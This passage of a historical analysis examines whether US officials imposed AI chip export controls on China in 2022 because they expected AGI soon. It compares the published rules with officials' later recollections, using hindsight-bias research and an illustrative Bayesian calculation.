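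He also gave a reason for using export controls that was unrelated to AI. Earlier that year the United States and its allies had cut off Russia's supply of technology after the invasion of Ukraine, and Sullivan said the Russians were now putting dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could not only prevent a transfer of technology but also harm an adversary and, over time, "degrade their battlefield capabilities." This experience may have made senior officials more willing to try controls on China in the autumn of 2022, whatever they thought about the future of AI.

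### The first rule and its reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the legal text of the October 2022 controls as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). In its statement of reasons, BIS said that advanced chips and supercomputers improve the processing and analysis of data, "including through artificial intelligence (AI) applications." It said China was using such systems to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using them to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens.

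According to BIS, all these uses were already happening, and AI helped soldiers, weapons designers and police do familiar jobs better. BIS did not discuss language models or the training of large models, and the words "frontier" and "general intelligence" do not appear among its reasons.

The press release gave one date connected with AI, which was 2030. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by then, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted one of its senior officials, Thea Kendler, making the same point. That target concerned China's position relative to other countries, so China could reach it with AI that was far from human-level, or miss it even if AGI already existed. The strongest language about AI in the press release is in a list of earlier actions near the end, where BIS mentions recent restrictions on chips "essential for highly capable artificial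 intelligence applications."

BIS justified the controls on chip-making equipment mainly with concerns about weapons of mass destruction and did not name AI directly. It cited a 2021 intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and said faster chips were critical for simulating nuclear explosions and missiles.

Part of the explanation for this emphasis is legal. One of the new controls required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they supplied no American goods. The 2018 export control act provides for controls on what Americans do, rather than what they ship, when the activity relates to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or foreign military intelligence. To use this power against chip factories, BIS had to connect them with such weapons. It argued that China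 had deliberately mixed its civilian and military industries, and that an American engineer therefore could not tell where the chips would end up.

Some companies found the connection between chips and weapons of mass destruction strained. One pointed out that no allied government had told its citizens that helping to make advanced chips in China could in itself support such weapons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS responded by narrowing the rule for Americans who work for companies based in the United States or closely allied countries. Replying to another comment, BIS acknowledged that some of the restricted work might be unrelated to such weapons, but it saw "a significant possibility" of a connection.

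How often the rule mentions nuclear weapons is therefore a poor measure of how much they mattered to the people who designed it. This fits Chhabra's later explanation that the nuclear case was true but easier for others to grasp than the one about language models. BIS's concern about nuclear weapons did predate the rule, though. Four of the Chinese organizations that the rule restricted further had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of supercomputers that American officials believed were used in nuclear explosive work.

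### Why BIS was in a hurry

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited an "urgent need" to counter China's actions as its reason for not asking for public comments first, and the restrictions on equipment took effect the day it released the rule. A year later, BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that with six months' notice, Chinese buyers could have acquired key machines and stockpiled parts for future supercomputers. This explanation is more ordinary than the race against AGI that someone might suspect after hearing the later interviews.

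A government that announces a ban on a valuable product before it takes effect gives buyers time to stockpile. Suppose a factory buys ten machines a year and learns in April that it can't buy any after October. It will try to buy thirty before the deadline, and the ban will have little effect for two or three years. The government should therefore act quickly whether it expects the machines to matter most in 2025 or in 2040.

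### Frontier models in the 2023 update

In October 2023, BIS added "advanced or frontier AI capabilities" to its reasons for the controls. It said these were particularly worrying and gave large dual-use foundation models as an example. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Foundation models are trained on a broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks, and dual-use models have both civilian and military uses. BIS said frontier models had the greatest potential for advanced warfare, and listed unmanned combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks among the applications.

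The list was still military, but the reason for restricting the chips had become more specific. In 2022 BIS had said that chips process data, and it now said that they train AI models. It had also found that some unrestricted chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones, so it restricted those too, while trying to avoid restricting most consumer chips.

ChatGPT came out between the two rules and made language models familiar, so the change could reflect a new concern or only new wording. "Frontier AI" was not yet a common term in Washington in 2022. But BIS's 2022 statement of reasons did not discuss training very large models at all, which it could have done without the term, as Khan and Buchanan had in 2020.

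This change in the government's view of AI is easy to miss in the press releases. In its October 2023 release, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred to "advanced AI capabilities" and repeated the 2022 examples of logistics, radar and jamming, but did not mention frontier models. In a companion notice adding Chinese chip designers to the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also justified the listings by citing what AI could do for weapons and surveillance.

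On 6 November 2023, Kendler went further than either text when she briefed companies on the new rules. According to an edited transcript, WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, she said officials had seen massive advances in frontier AI, and experts inside and outside the government had been working out which technologies to restrict. The aim was to keep China from obtaining what she called "dangerous absolute capabilities," which later models might have, and to keep a relative advantage over China in AI.

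An absolute capability, such as guiding an amateur through making a deadly virus, is dangerous even if the United States has a better model. A relative advantage matters in a contest, such as one between two air forces' targeting systems. AGI would raise both concerns, but so would much narrower systems. Kendler did not mention AGI or say when the dangerous capabilities might emerge, but her remark is the clearest sign in BIS's explanations up to that point that officials were restricting chips partly because of AI that did not yet exist.

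She also said that "our policy intent has not changed at all." The broad aim of limiting China's military use of AI had not changed, but the published reasons had, since in 2022 they were about what China was already doing. Perhaps she and her colleagues had been thinking about future models all along and saw no change. She also had a practical reason to stress continuity, since she was speaking to companies that wanted to know how much further the restrictions would go.

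By then, BIS was asking the public for help with problems that hardly arise unless one is worried about very large models. It asked whether a cloud provider could tell that a customer was training a dual-use foundation model, and whether engineers could design chips that would not work together beyond a certain number. Such a limit would let a company buy chips for ordinary purposes but prevent it from combining thousands of them for one enormous training run.

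### The memorandum of October 2024

The administration's fullest public statement about AI and national security came a year later, in a memorandum rather than a chip rule. On 24 October 2024, Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Addressed to the vice president, cabinet secretaries and heads of agencies, it is largely about how the American government should develop, protect and use AI. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), an official said Biden wanted to keep the American lead over rivals while building in safeguards.

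The memorandum calls AI "an era-defining technology" and describes a recent paradigm shift in the field. It was clearest in large language models but extended to "increasingly general-purpose and computationally intensive systems." Agencies that had used a separate tool for each job might in future use one system for many jobs.

The opening sections on policy and objectives come closest to mentioning AGI with the term "general-purpose", but the two ideas differ. A system is general-purpose if it can do many kinds of work, even if it does them only moderately well. A model that translates intercepted messages, writes code and drafts reports, each about as well as a new recruit, would be general-purpose but well short of AGI. The word "increasingly" indicates the direction of change, but not how far the technology will go.

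Officials who expected AGI in 2027 and officials who expected it in 2060 could also have agreed with what Biden and his staff wrote about timing. They wrote that predicting technological change with certainty was impossible, but that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose." They said the forces behind recent progress, including better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger training datasets, showed "little sign of abating."

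The memorandum does warn of risks from "current and near-future" AI, and it assigns the government's AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for several dangers, including "system autonomy," or the ability to act without human direction. A classified annex covers ways to counter adversaries' use of AI. Anything officials wrote there about China's most advanced models is not public.

The memorandum is much more explicit about compute than anything the government published with the first controls. It says the current paradigm "depends heavily on computational resources" and that to keep its lead, the United States must continue developing the most sophisticated AI chips. Buchanan had argued this in Foreign Affairs in 2020. The government acted on the idea in 2022 and made it explicit presidential policy in 2024.

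Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University the same day. He said that developing advanced AI "requires large volumes of advanced chips," according to an extract published by Boston Global Forum (2024) under the same title. He warned that unless the country used AI more quickly and comprehensively for its own security, "we risk squandering our hard-earned lead," as FedScoop reported. In that passage, he worried most that American agencies would be slow to adopt AI. He gave the whole speech to AI, which in 2022 he had put on a list with quantum computing.

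### The controls of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment. The Commerce Department said China could use the restricted products to build AI-powered weapons, according to MeriTalk. Raimondo said the aim was to impair China's ability to "indigenize" the production of dangerous technologies, meaning to make them without foreign help. The press release did not mention AGI, and keeping China from becoming self-sufficient is a long-term aim.

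The reason for including memory was more closely tied to large models. A week later, Gregory Allen of CSIS told Buchanan that some people thought memory's military connection was "a little bit more tenuous" than that of other chips. Buchanan, who had not worked on the rule, explained that this kind of memory had become vital to AI chips, "including for training large systems." He said this was only starting to be true in 2022. His explanation was technical and did not mention a weapon.

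### Buchanan while still in office

Their conversation on 9 December helps check what Buchanan said after leaving the White House. According to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), Allen brought up AGI himself, describing the October memorandum as "wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI." At least one expert reader therefore thought the memorandum dealt with AGI. Buchanan answered that it was about more general-purpose systems, "without getting into the AGI discussion." A little later he said that such systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence."

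Eighty-five days later he told Klein that a system deserving the name AGI was quite likely during Trump's presidency. He may have been more willing to forecast once he no longer spoke for the government. He may also have been impressed by new products, such as OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025. The questions probably mattered too, since Klein asked him when AGI would arrive and Allen didn't. He said nothing in December that contradicts his March forecast or shows that he already held that view.

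Allen pointed out to Buchanan that the law requires certain justifications for a rule, and that officials may have other reasons too. He asked directly whether Buchanan had already seen in 2022 that larger and more general models were coming, that they would have large consequences for national security, and that the government had to move quickly.

Buchanan would not answer for his colleagues, "because I did not have this conversation with other folks." He said he had been convinced since before he entered government that AI mattered for national security and that computing power mattered for AI. He called the military facts in the 2022 rule indisputable and said, "that's kind of all you need, I think." He left it to others to say what else they had been thinking. He then said there had been no doubt in his mind "for a while" about the importance of frontier AI.

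His remark about colleagues is ambiguous. He may have meant that he and the others never discussed frontier models in those terms in 2022, or only that he had not asked them before appearing in public. The second reading is more likely, because in the same interview he named Chhabra and McGuire as people who had been thinking about AI and compute. In either case, he had a clear opportunity to say that the group had expected human-level AI within a few years but did not, though an official in his position might have kept such an expectation to himself.

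Allen also complained that the reasoning in the 2024 memorandum would have been "lovely to include" in the 2022 rule. He thought the memorandum helped the first controls make much more sense, because its view of compute had been implicit in them. Stating that view in 2022, he thought, might have made the controls easier to explain to allies. Buchanan doubted that anyone should look for such explanations in "dense regulatory documents." He said senior officials had tried to explain themselves in Sullivan's September 2022 speech, but conceded that the argument was "not in the filing from the Bureau of Industry and Security, that's true."

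Sullivan's speech only partly supports Buchanan's account. Sullivan announced that the United States would seek the largest possible lead in chips, but he did not say this was because chips decide who leads in AI. When Buchanan mentioned the speech, Allen called it "the small yard, high fence speech," and Buchanan said yes. The published text does not contain that phrase. Both men knew the subject well and were speaking only 27 months later, but they attributed the famous phrase to the wrong speech.

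Other officials that December talked more about the American lead than about what AI would become. At the Reagan Library, Sullivan said that when Biden took office, serious people had expected China to dominate AI, and that the script had since "been flipped," according to the White House transcript.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the government for the first time set conditions on exports of AI models themselves, specifically the weights of the most advanced closed models. In a fact sheet released with the rule, the White House warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help develop weapons of mass destruction and support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. These dangers resemble those in the 2022 rule, but the White House now attributed them to powerful AI systems rather than to chips and supercomputers in general. The fact sheet did not mention AGI or when AI would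 reach any particular level.

Sullivan stressed AI's "breathtaking speed" when he spoke to reporters that day, the Washington Examiner reported, but the fact sheet had no such language.

### The record compared

The table lists the main statements. For the rules and the memorandum, it covers the government's reasons and aims but not the technical provisions.

| Statement | AI capability | AGI or an equivalent | Date |
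|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, September 2022 | AI as one of several computing technologies | None | "The coming decade," for technology in general |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | AI for military planning, autonomous systems and surveillance | None | China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2023 | Frontier models useful for weapons, warfare and cyberattacks | None | None |
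| Kendler, November 2023, in WTTL | Dangerous capabilities of future models | None | None |
| White House memorandum, October 2024 | Frontier AI and increasingly general-purpose systems | "General-purpose" comes nearest | None, but "near-future" risks |
| Commerce Department, December 2024, in MeriTalk | AI-powered weapons | None | None |
| Buchanan, December 2024, in CSIS | Frontier AI and general-purpose systems | Allen raised AGI and Buchanan set it aside | None |
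| White House fact sheet, January 2025 | Powerful AI that helps with weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance | None | None |

The government's published reasons for the controls in 2022 did not include concern about frontier models. That concern appeared in one rule in 2023 and was central to the 2024 memorandum. In later interviews, officials talked about scaling, frontier models and very capable general systems, which is much closer to the language of the last documents than the first.

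It is harder to say that urgency grew. In 2022 BIS used the word to explain why it had not consulted the public. In the 2023 rule on equipment, it cited "urgency and criticality" to justify acting before the more than 40 countries that coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to do the same. Under the 2024 memorandum, the government had to "urgently consider" how AI could change its own national security work. None of these passages mentions a date by which AI would become decisive.

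The government moved less hurriedly over the same period. The 2022 equipment restrictions took effect immediately, most of the 2023 changes took effect after about a month, and the Diffusion Framework came with a 120-day comment period that ran well into the next administration. Officials had good practical reasons to slow down, since the later rules affected more countries and companies. Still, anyone who treats the speed of the 2022 rules as a sign that officials expected AGI soon would have to explain why the government slowed down as its language about AI became more dramatic.

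The officials' accounts also differ in how well they match the record. McGuire's statement that very powerful models would become more important, "AGI or not," is close to the 2024 memorandum, and so is Sullivan's refusal to say when AGI would come. Buchanan's forecast of something like AGI by January 2029 goes beyond the reasons published with any of the controls, including the controls issued seven weeks earlier.

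## How much the recollections can prove

In 2025 and 2026 the former officials talked about more powerful AI, and with more confidence, than the government had when it issued the first controls. It is tempting to conclude that they restricted chips because they expected AGI within a few years. For that to be right, four things must all be true:

1. Someone involved in the policy had a short timeline in 2022.
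2. The people who decided on the controls shared it.
3. It affected what they decided.
4. The expected date moved them, and not just a general belief that AI would be important.

A member of the NSC staff might have expected AGI by 2027 and kept it to himself. He might have told Sullivan and failed to persuade him. Sullivan might have believed him but approved the controls because of Chinese missiles. Or Sullivan might have approved them because of AI, but would have approved the same rules even if he had not expected AGI until 2050.

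### What would count as evidence

The best proof that someone expected AGI soon would be a document from 2022 or earlier that gives a year or a probability, such as an email, a memo or a bet. None of the officials has pointed to one. McGuire remembers a theory that AI would get good "really fast," but he gave no year.

To learn what the decision-makers believed, a historian would want the papers that staff sent to Sullivan and Biden, or the memories of people who argued against the controls. Treasury officials would be useful witnesses because they would have had to answer any claim by the NSC staff that AGI was close. The Carnegie Endowment's account of their objections includes no argument about when AGI would arrive. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope." That shows Sullivan trusted the group enough to let it work, but he could have done so without sharing its expectations.

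If a draft rule became stricter after a briefing on AGI, that would suggest that a forecast affected the decision. The Situation Room exercise might have had such an effect, but the month it took place is unknown. The known influences on the timing, a long dispute between agencies and China's reaction to Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, had nothing to do with AGI.

It is hardest to show that the policy depended on when officials expected AGI, because nobody can rerun 2022 with officials who expected it much later. The closest alternative is to compare officials who disagreed. McGuire's colleagues were divided over the scaling laws, but by his account they all wanted the controls. Those who doubted scaling had less reason to expect AGI soon, so their support suggests that the policy did not depend on a short timeline.

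Most of this evidence is missing or classified, which leaves the interviews. The interviews rely on people's memories of what they used to expect, and psychologists have found that such memories tend to be biased in one direction.

### Nixon's trips and the students who predicted them

Hindsight bias is people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to remember expecting it more than they did. Fischhoff and Beyth tested for it in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; published as a journal article in 1975), using an earlier episode in American relations with China.

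The two psychologists gave university students in Israel a list of fifteen things that might happen on President Richard Nixon's 1972 trip to Beijing, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. A similar list for his trip to Moscow included an agreement on a joint space program. The students gave each outcome a probability from 0 to 100 percent, without knowing that anyone would ask about their answers again. After the trips, the psychologists asked them to write down the probabilities they had given or, if they had forgotten, the ones they would have given beforehand. Finally, the students marked which events they thought had happened.

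Fischhoff and Beyth compared the two sets of answers from 116 students. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67 percent among those who answered again after two weeks and 84 percent among those who answered again after three months or more. The effect was weaker for events they believed had not happened, where 57 percent mostly remembered lower probabilities than they had given, a result that could easily be chance.

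The errors could be large. According to the lines the researchers fitted to typical answers, a student who had given an outcome a 20 percent chance would remember giving it about 61 percent if she thought it had happened, and about 20 percent if she thought it had not. Careless answers could produce part of that gap, because the outcomes that happened had tended to get higher estimates. The share of students who erred in the expected direction is therefore more reliable evidence than the size of the error.

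Another 64 students made no predictions before the trips. After one or both trips, they estimated what they would have predicted. About two-thirds of them gave most of the events that happened higher probabilities than the real forecasters typically had. These students are the closest match for the officials, who in 2022, as far as anyone knows, did not write down a probability of AGI.

Later research confirms hindsight bias but suggests it is usually modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't. The effect was smaller for real events than for trivia questions. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991),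 an earlier review of 122 studies, also called the overall effect small.

Some replications have failed, but they were of a different 1975 experiment by Fischhoff, in which people read a short historical account, learned how it ended and then tried to judge it as if they did not know. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of that experiment, with 890 people, and two failures. Imagining not knowing an outcome is a different task from recalling one's own forecast.

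In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2025), Kreis, Hermann and colleagues asked 300 people to estimate the sugar content of foods, gave them some of the true figures, and then asked them to recall their original estimates. People remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. They also became better at estimating foods they had not seen before, so the researchers think the bias is a side effect of ordinary learning. On that view, an official who learned a great deal about AI between 2022 and 2025 could misremember his earlier opinion without vanity or dishonesty.

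### Early conviction, remembered after ChatGPT

Hindsight bias tends to exaggerate claims of early conviction like the officials'. They were speaking at least three years after the first controls, when AI had improved enormously and compute had proved as important as they had hoped. A chapter on hindsight published by the CIA (1999) predicts that the bias will be greater in foreign affairs professionals, because their careers and self-esteem depend on the presumed accuracy of their judgments. The chapter's test of this on a few analysts who had once given numerical forecasts produced results that pointed the same way but were not clear-cut.

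Buchanan's account is the least affected by this problem because he published his view of compute in 2020, so readers don't have to trust his memory on that point. He also told ChinaTalk that his ideas in 2021 were hypotheses he "couldn't prove to anyone," so he remembers that they were open to doubt.

Sullivan's claim has less support. His September 2022 speech treated AI as one part of computing, and it was much less emphatic than he later was when describing his conviction to The Wire China. He may have been less certain then than he now remembers, or he may have given a general audience a milder version of what he thought. He is aware that hindsight can mislead. He told ChinaTalk that going over painful decisions he made in office "with perfect hindsight" was "super problematic." But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible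 effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might.

One way to check for hindsight, recommended in the CIA's chapter, is to ask whether the opposite outcome would have been a surprise. If larger models had stopped improving in 2023, someone who had been sure of the scaling laws would have been astonished, but McGuire, by his own account, would not have been. Hindsight makes people remember being more certain than they were, so a memory of doubt is more trustworthy than a memory of confidence.

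After several years of rapid AI progress, hindsight bias should make Buchanan, Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire more likely to remember having expected AGI soon. Yet none of them has publicly claimed that in 2022 he expected it by a particular year. This is modest evidence that they had no such forecast, or at least none firm enough to remember.

Hindsight can also distort an account of causes. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms of the bias: misremembering one's own forecast, believing that the outcome had to happen, and believing that one could have foreseen it. They report that a coherent story strengthens the bias, and that people looking back tend to settle on one cause and neglect others. The story that a few specialists saw AI coming and persuaded a distracted government is coherent, and much of it seems true, but it gives little weight to the law the agency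 had to use, the example of the sanctions on Russia or the quarrel over Taiwan. Roese and Vohs say considering other explanations reduces the bias, which is a good reason to read these interviews alongside the Carnegie Endowment's history.

A correct forecast does not show that the forecaster accurately remembers his earlier views. Suppose an investor buys shares in a shipping company in January because they are cheap. In June he predicts that a canal will close and freight prices will jump, and in August both happen. His prediction was excellent, but it does not explain why he bought the shares. Similarly, the progress of AI up to December 2026 supports the forecast Buchanan gave Klein in March 2025, but it is not evidence of what he expected in October 2022.

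### What the speakers stand to gain

Chhabra heads national security policy at Anthropic, which sells frontier AI and campaigns for export controls. He told ChinaTalk that the company supports the controls because hardware will be America's advantage for the next several years, and because it does not want American chips in Chinese data centers that compete with American companies. So the controls help his employer commercially as well as serving the security aims he had in government. When ranking AI among the sources of national power, he acknowledged that he was "a little biased probably right now." Buchanan was also advising Anthropic and other companies by late 2025.

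Anthropic benefits if people believe that very powerful AI is close and that Chinese companies should not have the chips to build it. This gives both men a reason to emphasize short timelines. But the company has also given up business by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies based in other countries, which suggests that its leaders believe what they say about China. Neither man's connection with Anthropic could have affected a decision in 2022, though it could affect how he describes that decision now.

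Sullivan has reason to present the original chip controls as farsighted, because they are the policy he is best known for and his successors have loosened them. In his interview with The Wire China, he says the controls are working, and that this is why the Chinese government and its supporters in the West argue that resistance is futile. The mistakes he admits, such as moving too slowly to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths, concern execution rather than the purpose of the controls.

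It is less clear whether defending the policy gives Buchanan a reason to talk AGI up or down. If the controls were a response to imminent AGI, they look prescient to people who think it is arriving and like an expensive mistake to people who don't. An argument that works without AGI appeals to both groups. His remark that the controls need no AGI assumptions is therefore only partly an admission against interest, because it suits him as a former official whose policy is under attack, even though it goes against his interest as an adviser to an AI company.

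The officials' silence about AGI in 2022 is also limited evidence of their motives. A military case suited both the law and their audience, so they had reason to say less about AGI than they believed. Some of them now have reason to exaggerate its role.

### Why the controls stopped short

Hindsight can distort officials' recollections more easily than the record of what they did in 2022. If they believed AGI would arrive within a few years and decide the rivalry with China, their policy should reflect that belief. But the controls had large gaps, and the officials have explained several of them.

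Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Sullivan why the policy fell short of his goal of "as large of a lead as possible," and Sullivan said one reason was the risk of retaliation. Before issuing the controls, officials considered how China might respond, including by withholding rare earths, and they decided that cutting China off altogether would provoke a dramatic reaction. He told The Wire China that restraint also signaled that the United States could do more, so Beijing should be careful about how hard it hit back. China later restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and Sullivan considered that response manageable.

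He also wanted a threshold below which ordinary trade could continue. China could still buy chips for gaming and consumer electronics, and he rejected a technology expert's advice that the controls should be broad and include older chips. Finally, he had to win over allies, companies and a government with "very different views on this."

Concerns about retaliation and ordinary trade are weak evidence of whether an official expected AGI soon or much later. A cutoff of rare earths would hurt within months, so even an official who expected AGI in three years would have wanted to avoid it. That official would also have had no reason to ban chips that are useless for training large models.

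The decision to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese over chip-making equipment, instead of imposing the foreign direct product rule, looks more revealing. Sullivan concedes that China got more equipment as a result, and he still wonders whether negotiating was right. His reason was that coercion has "genuine longer-term costs," because allies who feel bullied will gradually reduce their dependence on the United States. An official who thought AGI would settle the competition by 2026 would have worried less about relations with the Dutch government in 2035.

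But an official who expected AGI soon would also have seen less harm in letting chipmaking equipment through, because it takes years to add much to the supply of chips. Both the downside of coercing allies and most of the benefit would come later. Sullivan was weighing one long-term interest against another, so the choice not to coerce allies fits well with expecting a long rivalry, but it is only weak evidence that he didn't expect AGI soon.

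The gaps in the restrictions on finished chips are more informative, because officials in a hurry should have been strictest there. For a year, the rules allowed China to buy powerful chips with slower connections. Sullivan now says the connection-speed criterion "didn't make sense" and that officials were learning as they went. The time they took to correct the mistake may show what they expected, though the mistake itself does not. If AGI was three years away, the government let a third of that time pass before closing the gap.

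High-bandwidth memory remained uncontrolled for more than two years. Buchanan wishes the government had acted on it sooner, and he told ChinaTalk that he would have wanted to do more in general, "especially given what I now know about how correct the general theory was." The phrase suggests that his confidence has grown since 2022. By his account, part of the delay arose because this memory was only becoming vital to AI in 2022.

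The table compares what each expectation would predict.

| Feature of the policy | AGI expected within a few years | Long rivalry expected |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on advanced AI chips for all Chinese buyers | Likely, because it works quickly | Likely, because commercial chips can reach the military |
| Restrictions on chip-making equipment | Less urgent | Likely, because they work over many years |
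| Negotiation with allies over equipment | Plausible, because equipment matters late | Plausible, because alliances matter for decades |
| Powerful chips with slower connections on sale for a year | Surprising, unless correcting the rule was hard | Less surprising |
| No memory controls until December 2024 | Surprising, unless officials missed its importance | Less surprising |
| Continued sale of gaming and consumer chips | Likely | Likely |

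A long rivalry with China explains every row at least as well as a short timeline to AGI does, and explains some rows better. It also explains where the method came from. Sullivan credits the first Trump administration with inventing this kind of restriction when it blocked China from buying ASML's most advanced machines, and says his team extended the idea to chips. Chhabra spoke of "a multi-decade contest" over technology, which needs support from both parties because it will outlast any one administration. In the same conversation, he predicted transformative AI within three years, so a person can believe in both the long rivalry and the short timeline.

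This comparison is limited because the finished policy shows what the government was willing to do, not what each staff member wanted. Buchanan wanted tougher rules throughout. Chhabra, asked whether the government could have done more, and faster, said "of course the answer is yes," and attributed the pace to a balance between security and industry interests. Some staff could have had short timelines and lost part of the argument. In that case, the gaps would be evidence against decision-makers sharing those timelines, but not against anyone holding them.

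### The weight of one recollection

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much a single interview should change someone's mind. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader thinks each of the four conditions is two-thirds likely if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then

(2/3)⁴ = 16/81 ≈ 20 percent.

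She then hears a former official recall that he and his colleagues saw very powerful AI coming. She thinks there is a 48 percent chance that he would say this if short timelines drove the controls, and a 30 percent chance that he would say it if they did not. The recollection is 1.6 times as likely in the first case. In 1,000 imaginary administrations, short timelines drove the policy in 200, and 96 of those produce the recollection. They did not drive it in the other 800, but 240 of those produce the recollection anyway. The new probability is

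96 / (96 + 240) ≈ 29 percent.

So the interview should make her somewhat more inclined to believe that timelines drove the policy, though she should still think it probably false. The change is small because hindsight and self-interest lead officials to say such things even when a short timeline played no part. If only 10 percent of officials would say it in that case, instead of 30 percent, the same recollection would raise her estimate to about 55 percent.

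Several interviews are weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts, because these officials worked together, watched the same products appear and, in three cases, answered questions from the same host. Three similar accounts given independently would raise the probability that timelines drove the policy to about 51 percent. The probability is about 33 percent if the second and third accounts are each only 1.1 times as likely when timelines drove the policy as when they did not.

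She should count denials too. McGuire said that he and his colleagues did not base the policy on an intelligence explosion. Suppose he would be half as likely to say this if short timelines drove the controls as if they did not. If she combines his denial with only the first recollection, her estimate falls to about 17 percent, slightly below where she started.

A document from the time could change her estimate far more. If the government released a memo from the summer of 2022 urging Biden to restrict chips because AGI would arrive by 2027, she might consider that 20 times as likely if timelines drove the policy as if they didn't. Her estimate would then rise from 17 percent to 80 percent. If the government instead released all the relevant files and they contained nothing like that memo, she might consider that only 0.3 times as likely if timelines drove the policy as if they didn't, and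 her estimate would fall from 17 percent to about 6 percent.
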